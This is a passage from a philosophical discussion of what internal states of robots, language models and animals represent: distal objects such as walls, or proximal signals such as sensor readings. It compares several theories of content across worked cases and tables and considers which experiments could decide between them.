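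Of the studies Williams cites, a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues is the closest to this experiment. They fitted probes for latitude and longitude to two models, then pushed the activations for a city away from its correct coordinates. The models became much worse at completing sentences about which country the city is in. Pushing the activations towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly. Williams notes that both models had only been pre-trained, so by his account the researchers should have measured whether the models' answers were probable, not whether they were true. He also notes that the study didn't compare geography with any structure in the text.

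### Does the answer need a task that concerns the world?

The octopus's map can show how the experiment would work. Suppose A rounds any walk of more than 20 minutes to "half an hour". She writes that the spring is 10 minutes from the hut, that the cave is 15 minutes from the spring, and that the cave is half an hour from the hut. The route through the spring takes only 25 minutes, so no layout of the three places fits her times exactly.

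The octopus could memorise the times. For three places that takes three entries, but for 20 places along the path it would take 190. It could instead keep one number for each place and add a rule about A's rounding. The second method needs far less memory and predicts times that A hasn't mentioned. So even an octopus that cares only about messages has a reason to build something like a map of the island.

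The first two rows below show Williams's comparison. The octopus uses the rounding rule throughout, but its three numbers match either the real island or the half-hour A writes for the longest walk.

| The octopus's numbers | Hut to spring | Spring to cave | Hut to cave | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 25 (the real island) | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | half an hour | 3 of 3 |
| 0, 10, 30 (closer to A's half-hour) | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | half an hour | 2 of 3 |
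| 0, 10, 50 (the island after a landslide) | 10 minutes | half an hour | half an hour | 2 of 3 |

In the first two rows, the octopus predicts A's messages better when its numbers match the island than when they match what she literally writes. So Williams is right that a purely textual task doesn't force a system to rely on surface statistics.

In the third row, a landslide blocks the path, and the walk from the spring to the cave now takes 40 minutes. A hasn't been to the cave since and still writes 15. An octopus whose numbers matched the island after the landslide would predict her messages worse than one that kept the old numbers. So the octopus does best with the numbers that predict what A will write, once it has allowed for her rounding. Before the landslide, those numbers happened to match the island.

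Williams's experiment can rule out a simple textual structure as the content, such as the times as written or the city name that most often follows "Australia", but not a more complicated one. For capitals, that structure might be what well-informed people write, which would be at least as useful to a pre-trained model as the facts. The same problem arose with the robot that corrected for reflectance, because after each single reading was ruled out, a combination of readings could still be the content.

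Naturalness doesn't clearly favour the calendar over a pattern in text as what the model represents. A defender of the map might say that a hidden layout is a much more natural thing to represent than a complicated pattern in messages. That is fair when the pattern is a long list, as the many words that reflect the time of year seem to be. But the regularity Karkada and colleagues found is simple, since the score for two months depends on the interval between them. "Two months apart in the year" and "as strongly linked in text as months two apart" are not very different in complexity.

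The defender could also point out that most texts have many authors, who make different mistakes. If dozens of castaways wrote about the path and checked it often, the layout that best predicted their messages would be very close to the real one. This makes the map more accurate and helps explain why text-only training can produce such useful models. But it doesn't settle what the map is about, because a better match between the writers and the island improves both correspondences.

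Even the textual candidate may extend slightly beyond the octopus's inputs. A state that tracks what A is likely to write concerns A's habits and memories, which are not on the cable, but it still isn't about the cave.

Williams concludes only that handling nothing but text is no barrier in principle, and that more experiments are needed to find out whether real models exploit such correspondences. That claim holds in the sense that a system with a textual task can contain and use a state that matches the world. For the state to be about the world rather than about what people write, matching the text but not the world has to count as a failure. Training on whether answers are true could do this, and so could a function the system acquires in deployment. If a new castaway on A's island relied on the octopus for directions, the octopus's old numbers would be wrong once the landslide happened,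 however well they predicted A's messages.

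## The view that there is no fact to settle

The octopus's numbers matched both the island and A's messages, and the flag of the robot that corrects for reflectance matched both a distance and a ratio of readings. Perhaps such cases have no single right answer. Two philosophers give very different reasons for thinking so. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, argues that some states have several contents at once. On a view like his, the flag could be about both the wall and the reading. Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, treats content as something investigators add when they describe a system. On her view, there are facts about how the flag works and what sets it off, but no further fact about whether it represents the wall or the reading.

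### One state with several contents

Bergman starts from the long dispute over whether the frog's cell represents food, a fly or a small dark moving thing. The two sides disagree even about which answer a good theory should give. One side favours food because it wants content to make sense of the frog's behaviour, while the other favours dark moving things because it wants content to reflect what the frog can tell apart. Yet nobody thinks the cell represents distant helicopters. Bergman explains this by saying that the cell has several contents and each side has picked out one of them.

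Disagreement alone is weak evidence for this, since philosophers disagree about most things. But Bergman also has a theory that predicts the pattern. On this theory, roughly, a state represents every condition that had to hold for it to work as it did when the animal's ancestors succeeded. The frog's ancestors ate because a speck flew past and the speck was an insect, so the cell represents both conditions.

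*Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) proposes two tests that limit how much indeterminacy a theory of content can accept. The contents must still serve the purposes people expect of content, such as setting a standard for mistakes and making sense of behaviour. The theory must also account for the contents that people actually attribute. Bergman thinks the frog's cell passes the first test because its contents are compatible, whereas a cell that represented an insect as both present and absent would be useless. When the frog snaps at a pellet, the cell correctly represents a passing speck but incorrectly represents a passing insect, so correctness becomes a matter of degree.

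Human beliefs are harder for this view to accommodate, because most people think a belief has one definite content, apart from any vagueness. Bergman expects inference and learning to narrow the possible contents. Suppose a frog swallows a few pellets and learns to ignore specks that follow the pop of an airgun. If its cell were about specks, the frog would now be missing specks it used to register. But it has become better at finding food, which suggests the cell was about food or flies all along. The one-sensor robot doesn't learn or draw inferences, so neither process narrows the content of its flag.

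### Does the indeterminacy reach the sensor?

Bergman's example so far concerns only the vertical question. His simple theory also allows the cell to represent an image on the retina, since the frog's ancestors needed that image to catch anything, but he finds this implausible. In 2021 he suggested that one might tolerate such contents as marginal cases if someone could explain what makes them marginal. In 2024 he described a dilemma between accepting them and retreating to a theory with less indeterminacy, and he didn't resolve it.

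Anyone who says a state is indeterminate between distal and proximal content therefore goes further than Bergman does. His argument from disagreement gives little support for this kind of indeterminacy in the frog, because hardly anyone thinks the frog represents its own retina. The argument works better for the robot, because people do disagree about whether the flag is about the wall.

Bergman mentions two measures from Manolo Martínez for ranking the candidates: how likely a candidate is to be true when the state occurs, and how much the system can expect to gain when the candidate is true. Suppose 80 of the one-sensor robot's 100 approaches end at a white wall and 20 at a wall with reflectance 0.5. Under specification B, "stop 10 cm from the wall", a stop at 10 cm is worth 1 and any other stop is worth 0. Under specification A, "stop when s reaches 100", every stop at that reading is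 worth 1.

| Candidate content | True when the flag is up | Average gain when true, under B | Average gain when true, under A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reading is 100 | 100% | 0.8 | 1 |
| The wall is 10 cm away | 80% | 1 | 1 |

Under B, each candidate does better on one measure, as specks and insects each do in the frog case. It therefore seems reasonable to treat the flag as having both contents. In front of the darker wall, the flag is right about the reading and wrong about the distance. Under A, the wall does worse on one measure and no better on the other. If the specification is the robot's only source of functions, the wall isn't a candidate, because success never required it.

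If a robot was trained near real walls, Bergman's simple theory might count the wall among the flag's contents, even under a sensor-level specification. His explanation of the frog's success begins with the speck, before any image reaches the retina. A similar explanation of the robot's success would begin with a wall, even if the trainers scored only the readings. A follower of Shea would object that the wall explains success only through the reading, but the simple theory has no rule that excludes conditions that explain success indirectly.

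### A function, an environment and a gloss

Egan denies that cognitive science needs content to explain how a mechanism works. On her account, a theorist begins by identifying the mathematical function that the mechanism computes. According to one theory of reaching, for example, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If the hand is at (2, 1) and a cup is at (5, 5), the result is (3, 4). The subtraction is not specific to hands or cups, and could also guide a ship to a harbour.

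The theorist then adds facts about the surroundings that explain why the computation is useful. In a theory of vision that Egan discusses, the brain works out a moving object's three-dimensional shape from three views of four points on it. The method succeeds because most objects keep their shape as they move. The explanation is complete once the theorist has the function, how the mechanism computes it, and the relevant facts about the surroundings. Saying that a state *represents* the object's shape adds what Egan calls a gloss, which connects the theory to the ability people first wanted to explain.

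For the robot that corrects for reflectance, the function is the formula that calculates a number, d, from its two readings, and the main fact about its surroundings is that d equals the distance to the wall when the sensors work. Both facts hold whether the specification says "stop 10 cm from the wall" or "stop when s/r reaches 100". Someone explaining why the robot doesn't hit walls will naturally say that d represents distance, while a technician checking the wiring might say that it represents a ratio of readings. On Egan's view, neither has discovered something that the other missed. The designers' purpose may make one gloss more useful, but it doesn't make that gloss true and the other false.

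### Can the robot still be wrong about the wall?

Egan allows for mistakes in the computation itself. If an adding machine receives 57 and 43 and ends up in the state that stands for 99, it has miscomputed. If damage puts it into a state that stands for no number, it has malfunctioned rather than miscomputed. She thinks the function and the mapping from physical states to numbers determine what counts as a mistake, regardless of the machine's history. They also supply a kind of content, since the machine misrepresents the sum of 57 and 43. But that content is about numbers, which are neither in front of a sensor nor at its surface.

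This standard misses some errors that matter. When the robot's reflectance sensor stuck, the robot calculated correctly but stopped more than 4 cm too far from the wall.

A deflationist can explain this easily. The sensor no longer returned the wall's reflectance, so the number no longer equalled the distance. She can also call the robot wrong about the wall, because Egan grants that states described as having content can be said to misrepresent. But that verdict depends on the gloss about distance, and under the technician's gloss the same state was correct. This doesn't hinder an engineer repairing the robot, who can compare d with a tape measure. But the deflationist gives up the idea that the robot was wrong regardless of who was describing it.

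The mathematical standard may also depend more on the theorist than Egan suggests. If a fault makes the one-sensor robot's flag go up at 50, we could say that the robot has miscomputed whether s has reached 100, or that it has correctly computed whether s has reached 50. The second description fits its behaviour better, but Specification A settles the matter in favour of the first, because it is practically a statement of the function that the designers wanted. In a trained network, nobody wrote down what each part should compute, so a theorist has to infer it from what the part does and then decide which of its outputs to count as mistakes.

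### "Representation" in machine learning

According to Sprevak and Fallon, the philosophers Nina Poth and Annika Schuster hold that the concept of representation in AI differs fundamentally from the concepts in cognitive science and scientific modelling. The differences concern semantic content, the ability to misrepresent, and use.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a usage that would fit this view. Machine-learning researchers fairly often call a state a representation of anything it carries information about. In this usage, a network's hidden layer represents the input simply because it depends on it, and your heart rate represents how excited you are. This usage gives no account of error. For example, someone wearing glasses that flip the image may reach left for a cup on her right, yet her visual states carry as much information about the cup's location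 as anyone's.

In this sense, the robot's flag represents both the reading and the wall under either specification, and never misrepresents them. A researcher who reports that a network "represents" distance may therefore be making no claim about whether the network can be wrong about distance. Poth and Schuster's contrast is a good reason not to read philosophical claims into such reports.

Artificial systems may still have the kind of representation that cognitive scientists attribute to animals, because how researchers use a word doesn't determine which states a robot has. Baker and colleagues also describe a stricter usage, which requires the information to be relevant to a system's goals or in a form that later processing could readily use, and they apply it to self-driving cars as well as rats. Poth and Schuster's claim that the concepts differ is independent of Egan's, because someone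 could accept it and still think there are facts about content in brains, machines or both.

### Heemskerk's case from face cells

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that content sometimes belongs to the explanation itself. He accepts two of Egan's requirements. Scientists must distinguish states partly by their content, so that a change in content would change what the system does or how it does it. The content must also depend on a natural relation between the state and what it is about, not on what is convenient for communication.

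Heemskerk's example is a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao of cells that help macaques recognise faces. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for "shape" (the arrangement of features such as the eyes and hairline) and 25 for "appearance" (features such as skin texture). In their model, each cell multiplies these numbers by its own weights and adds the results. To simplify, suppose a face has just two numbers, 3 for shape and 5 for appearance. A cell with weights (1, 0) gives 3 and a cell with weights (0, 1) gives 5. Both cells perform the same operation, and Heemskerk argues that only their contents distinguish them.

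Egan could reply that different weights make different functions. Heemskerk anticipates this and says that no mathematical principle fixes the weights, and that researchers find them by seeing which features of a face drive the cell. But Egan's explanation of the toad already includes what makes its cells fire. She can explain the face cells the same way and regard "represents shape" as shorthand for what makes them fire.

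In his better argument, Heemskerk limits content to what a system can both pick up from its surroundings and recover in later processing. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons that receive its signals respond to any rate above 50 as they would to 50. An experimenter could tell the colour from the neuron's firing rate, but the rest of the brain could not. This limit doesn't depend on anyone's interests. It also leads him to treat some of the scientists' own language as a gloss. Chang and Tsao define "shape" precisely but not "face", so he denies that their study shows that any cell represents faces.

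### Does the reply carry over to artefacts?

Part of Heemskerk's method works better for machines than for brains. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces from the activity of about 200 cells, but it is still only a hypothesis that the macaque's brain decodes this activity in the same way. By contrast, engineers can follow every connection from a robot's flag to its motors, and researchers can test what information a language model uses by intervening on its states.

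His limits don't settle the distality problem. The one-sensor robot can't distinguish a white wall from a darker one that is closer, so a rule against contents that a system can't detect would seem to favour the sensor reading as the content, even if the designers wanted the robot to stop at 10 cm. The robot that corrects for reflectance can tell these walls apart, but any later process that can recover the distance from its flag can also recover the ratio of readings.

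Heemskerk follows Egan in taking the relevant contents to be distal from the start, and he wasn't trying to solve this problem. He recommends looking at abilities that end in the outside world, such as recognising faces. Under that recommendation, a robot built to stop 10 cm from a wall represents its distance from the wall. But if the robot is built to stop when its sensor gives a certain reading, the ability to be explained ends at the sensor, and Heemskerk's defence gives no reason to look further.

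The requirement he takes over from Egan creates another difficulty for realists who rely on specifications. The robots built to specifications A and B have the same parts and run the same code. If their flags differ in content, that difference changes neither what the robots do nor how they do it, so it fails the requirement. To keep the difference, a realist has to say that content explains success and failure as well as behaviour. On this view, the late stop in front of a darker wall was a failure under B because the flag was wrong about the distance. Egan would answer that the specification and a tape measure already explain the failure.

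## Where the views disagree, case by case, and what tests can show

Even if a specification and a tape measure already explain the robot's late stop, the dispute between Egan and her opponents matters to anyone who wants to know whether a machine is mistaken about the world or has only failed to do what somebody hoped. The views give quite different answers to that question.

### The verdicts

Three of the cases are robots with hand-written code: the one-sensor robot built to specification A, the same robot built to specification B, and the robot that also measures the wall's reflectance and is built to stop when s/r reaches 100.

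In the table, "task functions" refers to Shea's theory, and "purposes" refers to the view that *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* defends. Schulte combines constancy with function, while Burge relies on constancy without function. Bergman allows a state to have several contents, and Egan denies that there is a fact about which content it has. An asterisk marks a verdict that follows from a view but isn't stated by its defenders. Every verdict on the robots has an asterisk because the robots are invented.

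| View | One sensor, A: "stop when s reaches 100" | One sensor, B: "stop 10 cm from the wall" | Two sensors: "stop when s/r reaches 100" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task functions | No content, because stopping isn't robust* | No content, because stopping isn't robust* | At most the ratio, because success never depends on distance* |
| Purposes | The wall if the engineer wanted to keep the robot off walls, otherwise the reading* | The wall, because people want the robot to stop there* | The distance if the engineer cared about it, otherwise the ratio* |
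| Training history | No content, because nobody trained it* | No content, because nobody trained it* | No content, because nobody trained it* |
| Constancy with function | At most the reading, because nothing corrects for reflectance* | At most the reading, because nothing corrects for reflectance* | At most the ratio, because the correction has no function concerning distance* |
| Constancy alone | No content, because the flag only registers a signal* | No content, because the flag only registers a signal* | The distance, if the robot counts as estimating it* |
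| Structural correspondence | No content, because one flag has too little structure* | No content, because one flag has too little structure* | At most the ratio, because matching distances isn't the task* |
| Several contents | The reading, because success never required a wall* | The reading and the wall, because both explain success* | The ratio, because success never required a distance* |
| No fact | No fact, because "wall" and "reading" are both glosses* | No fact, because "wall" and "reading" are both glosses* | No fact, because "distance" and "ratio" are both glosses* |

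Specification B mentions the wall, but the flag is about the wall on only two of the eight views. It would also be about the wall on Shea's theory if the robot had an echo sensor as well, because the robot would then stop at the right place in response to different kinds of input. In the last column, the specification mentions only signals, but the flag can still be about distance if the engineer cared about distance or if constancy alone is enough.

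The other two cases are trained systems. In one, developers train a text predictor only to continue text, and a company later uses it to answer factual questions without changing its weights. In the other, the agent is the robot that learned to approach a white wall for a reward, which a program calculated from the robot's sensor readings. The row on proper functions gives the view that Butlin applied to GPT-3.

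| View | Text predictor before deployment | Text predictor after deployment | Agent trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task functions | Text, because facts help only through what people write* | The facts, if putting the model to use counts as design* | The wall, if learning stabilised reaching it and not just the reward* |
| Proper functions | Words and their order, because the model's task is to continue text | No change, because later use didn't shape the model | Whatever its makers' intended task requires it to track* |
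| Purposes | Text, if people use it only to predict text* | The facts, in components that help it answer | The wall, if people use the robot to reach walls* |
| Training history | Mostly text, but the world in limited domains | No change, because use alone isn't training* | Whatever helped to earn reward by being tracked* |
| Structural correspondence | The world, if matching it improves predictions | No change, if training sets the task* | The surroundings, if matching them earns reward* |
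| Constancy, with or without function | No verdict, because these theories concern perception* | No verdict, because these theories concern perception* | The wall, if processing corrects for changing signals (Schulte also requires a function)* |
| Several contents | Text and perhaps the world, if both explain its success* | No change, because its history is the same* | The reading and perhaps the wall, if both explain its success* |
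| No fact | No fact, because content is a gloss* | No fact, because content is a gloss* | No fact, because content is a gloss* |

The judgment about training history before deployment is based on the vector grounding argument. Goldstein and Levinstein are more willing to attribute representations to a model at this stage, because they think that learning to predict text builds internal models that help determine what it does next.

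### What designers meant and what users do later

Shea's theory offers the most support for a sensor-level verdict, but even he does not accept premise 3 of the argument from the specification, which assumes that designers gave the machine only what they wrote down. His definition refers to what somebody "intentionally designed" a system to do, and he says that this depends on the designer's mental states. A written specification is only evidence of those states. His verdict on the two-sensor robot therefore holds only if the engineer wanted nothing beyond what she wrote.

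The harder question is whether using something that already exists counts as design. Shea gives the example of someone using a glow worm as a switch to turn on the heating when it gets dark. He treats this as a case where intentional design produces a task function, even though nobody made the worm. If using the worm this way is design, then using a finished language model to answer questions seems to be design too. Answering them correctly would become a task function if the model could do it robustly, for instance when people phrase the same question differently.

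Butlin's distinction between proper functions and later uses blocks this conclusion, because the company's use did not shape the model. But using a model is hard to separate from modifying it. Suppose the company adds a sentence before every question telling the model to answer truthfully. The company has arguably modified its product, and the model's states might then be about the facts even though no weight has changed. Someone who finds that odd has a reason to hold that plain use and added instructions can both affect what the states are about, or that neither can.

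The glow worm also illustrates derived content. Suppose the switch's owner wants heating only in the evening. If a child puts a box over the worm at noon and the heating comes on, the switch has made a mistake about the time of day. The worm may still have responded to the dark exactly as evolution shaped it to, which is a separate standard that doesn't come from the owner.

Whether a derived standard is enough depends on what someone wants to explain. Shea sets design aside only because he wants to explain where content first comes from, so an engineer can accept that the flag has derived content without disagreeing with him. Disagreement arises only when someone claims that the machine has content independently of its makers and users.

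### Selected for tracking what?

The training-history view depends on selection favouring one condition over another. Shea's reply about frogs showed that this is possible even when two properties always occur together. But a signal and its usual cause are links in one causal chain, and both help to bring about the result. To choose between them, Shea needs the further idea that an outcome contributed *directly* to the behaviour's survival, and two of his examples suggest that learning can favour a more proximal condition than one might have hoped for. A child learns to clap because a parent smiles, and the clapping acquires the function of making the parent smile. A rat learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain, and this gives it new task functions although the stimulation does nothing for its survival.

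A chatbot trained on people's ratings is a lot like the child, because the feedback reinforced behaviour that won approval. An agent whose reward comes from a program that reads its sensors is closer to the rat, since its task may be to produce the readings that release the reward. Shea regards cases like the rat's as marginal because, although they provide real content, content explains most where evolution, learning and survival all favour the same outcome, as when an animal gets food. Learning is the only one of these three that applies to most trained machines.

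The same ambiguity arises when Butlin applies Dretske's conditions to AlexNet, an image classifier. He says that a pattern of activation comes to produce the answer "panda" because it correlates with images of pandas, and he counts these images as features of the network's environment. But AlexNet receives pixel arrays, so an image of a panda is at its input surface, and the network could meet Dretske's conditions without any of its states being about an animal.

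An imaginary case from the philosopher Paul Pietroski tests how far beyond the sensory signal a representation's content can lie if selection determines that content. Creatures called kimus like the red of the setting sun, so they climb hills at dusk and avoid the snorfs, which hunt only in the valleys. The kimus can't detect snorfs. Pietroski expects us to say that they represent redness. Shea replies that kimus as simple as the systems he discusses would represent the direction that is free of snorfs, because the absence of snorfs there explains why climbing kept them alive.

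Snorfs affect which kimus survive because they eat the ones that stay in the valley, whatever those kimus see. A training formula contains nothing that plays the snorfs' role, but a whole development process might. Suppose engineers train ten robots on recorded readings alone, test them in a corridor, and scrap the six that hit walls. The walls helped determine which four remain, although the formula has no term for walls. If developers discard versions of a language model that give false answers, the surviving version has a selection history that depends on the facts. This selection supports distal content only if the discarded versions lacked the state in question or used it less well. Even then, people set the standard for scrapping the robots.

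### Can processing choose the content by itself?

The two-sensor robot is the clearest case. When its reflectance sensor sticks at 0.5, it stops 14.1 cm from a white wall. On Burge's view, we can say that the robot misestimated the distance, while on Schulte's view it was right about the ratio, because the specification concerns only the ratio. Both sides know every line of the robot's code, so no further discovery about its processing would settle the disagreement.

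A similar gap appears in research on what a physical system computes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers what would give an internal state a content like "those two faces have the same expression". To simplify the discussion, it assumes that the system's inputs and outputs already have content.

That assumption would decide the robot's case in advance. The robot sets a flag by dividing one input by the other and comparing the result with a threshold. If the inputs mean "the wall's reflectance" and "the light that came back", the flag means "the wall is 10 cm away". If they are just two numbers, the flag means "the ratio is 100". Whether the flag's content is distal or proximal therefore depends on the content of the inputs, which something other than the processing has to determine.

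Burge could object that vision scientists start from light on the retina, not from distal inputs, and explain how the visual system gets from there to an estimate of an object's size. That is true, but they also start with an animal that plainly sees objects, whereas the two sides dispute whether the robot estimates anything.

### When two worlds produce one input

It would be convenient if a clever enough experiment on the robot's behaviour could decide. There is a limit on what any such experiment can show. Let x be everything that has reached a system's inputs so far, including rewards and any readings that its own movements caused. Suppose that x, together with the system's starting state, determines its present internal state:

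m = g(x)

If two situations in the world produce the same x, they also produce the same m, and the system behaves the same way in both. (If the system includes some randomness, each possible state has the same probability in both.) For example, a wall with reflectance 0.5 at 10 cm gives readings of r = 0.5 and s = 50. A white wall at 14.1 cm gives the same readings when the reflectance sensor is stuck at 0.5, so the robot stops in both cases.

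A proximal candidate for the content of a state m is always available. If X is the set of all input histories that lead to m, then m occurs exactly when the input history belongs to X, so "the input history belongs to X" fits the state perfectly, however complicated X is. A distal candidate can at best fit equally well. More experiments of the same kind won't change this, and neither will letting the robot explore, because whatever it discovers by moving arrives as more input.

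The limit applies to people too. Someone looking at a chair receives the same input as someone looking at a perfect illusion of one, but we don't conclude that people never see chairs. On Shea's view, a system can represent something without being able to tell it apart from everything that looks the same to it. He gives the example of a toad that moves to a place full of small dark moving things that aren't flies. If the toad's state represents flies, its repeated errors help explain why it does badly. That explanation isn't available if the state represents only what the toad can tell apart, because then the toad is always right.

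Neander, who ties content to what an animal can discriminate, could answer that the toad does badly because small dark things there aren't food. So the example doesn't refute her, but it does show that the limit concerns evidence. Behaviour alone can't establish whether a system has a distal content or a complicated proximal one, though other evidence might.

### What three tests can establish

One test changes the signal while the world stays the same. Put the two-sensor robot 10 cm from a white wall, then repaint the wall so that its reflectance is 0.25. The infrared reading falls from 100 to 25 and the flag stays up, so the flag isn't tracking that reading alone. Now put a filter over the infrared sensor that halves the light reaching it. Then

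s/r = 5,000/d²

and the robot stops about 7.1 cm from the wall. The flag has followed the ratio and missed the distance.

Repainting the wall ruled out a simple proximal candidate, but the filter didn't rule out the distal one. A state that represents distance can still be wrong, and a filter over a sensor could easily make it wrong. This test can rule out some simple signals as what a state represents, but it can't rule out a combination of them.

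A different test is to give the robot a new sensor. Suppose an echo sensor replaces both light sensors as the source of the robot's distance estimate, so that the flag goes up when an echo returns after 0.58 milliseconds. If the rest of the robot works as before, its later processing doesn't depend on light. The flag can no longer be tracking the ratio of light readings, but it could still be tracking the wall's distance.

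But someone had to convert echo times into centimetres, and she needed to know real distances to do it. The successful transfer might therefore reflect her knowledge of walls rather than the robot's. It would be stronger evidence if the robot learned to use the new sensor from its own errors. Even then, a critic could propose "the ratio is 100 or the echo takes 0.58 milliseconds" as the content, so the result matters most to theories that count long disjunctions against a candidate content.

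Research on large networks uses a comparison that resembles this test but differs from it. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, come to organise their states in similar ways because the data come from the same reality. As evidence, they compared which inputs each network treats as similar. For example, a text model and an image model agree if both treat cats as more similar to dogs than to bridges. Huh and colleagues found that this kind of agreement grows as models get larger and better.

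*The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that such agreement can't determine what any state represents, because it is only a match between patterns. It also describes a 2026 reanalysis by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that larger models offer more opportunities for chance matches. When they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, though some more local agreement remained. These studies also don't check whether a state taken from one network still guides success with the other network's inputs, which is what makes a new sensor a test of use.

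The remaining test changes the internal state but not the world or the signal. If an experimenter forces the robot's flag up when the wall is 20 cm away, the robot stops there. This shows that the flag controls the motors, which a correlation between the flag and the wall could not show.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) ran a test of this kind on language models, using a country-to-capital vector. Williams reports that adding the vector often left the answer unchanged but raised the right city in the model's ranking of possible next words. The researchers scored this as one divided by the city's rank, so a rise from tenth place to second would take the score from 0.1 to 0.5. The vector had no effect in 37% of cases, but the method failed less often for some other relations, such as turning a verb into its past tense.

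Where it worked, this is good evidence that the models use one step for many countries rather than retrieving each answer separately. But it isn't evidence that the step concerns capitals rather than the names people write after "the capital of". The past-tense result shows why, since the models use the same kind of mechanism there for a relation between two words.

### What the evidence leaves to theory

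Inferring what a state represents from how a system uses it requires a standard for good performance. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes that a system uses the information in a state if altering the state makes the system perform worse by some measure. She is willing to stipulate the task that the measure reflects, whereas Williams wants a task that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. This matters for the distality problem because the choice of task can determine the result, as it did when one edit repaired the librarian's copy of a model and damaged the linguist's.

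Theories also differ in the evidence they require for content. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) distinguishes between finding spatial information in a system, showing that the system uses this information to tell locations apart, and showing that it uses spatial relations to infer routes. A theory that ties content to inference may treat the ability to infer routes as part of what makes a state about places. A teleosemantic theory may instead require that one part of the system produces the state for another part to use, or that selection favoured its use. So an experiment can give one theorist all the evidence they need while another still needs facts about the system's history.

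We can find out some of those facts. Engineers can say what they wanted, and researchers who have the training data can repeat the training with one thing changed. For example, investigators wrongly marked 20 honest travellers' payments as fraudulent in the bank's table. Researchers could correct those 20 marks and train a second network from the same starting weights. If only the first network flags honest travellers, the wrong marks caused the difference.

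A defender of training history would take this as evidence that training had shaped the first network to track the investigators' marks, and so that it represented the marks correctly when it flagged an honest traveller. If the bank was using that network to catch thieves, a defender of deployment functions would say that it had misrepresented the traveller as a thief. Egan would accept the experimental result and both descriptions, but would deny that the two defenders had anything further to disagree about.
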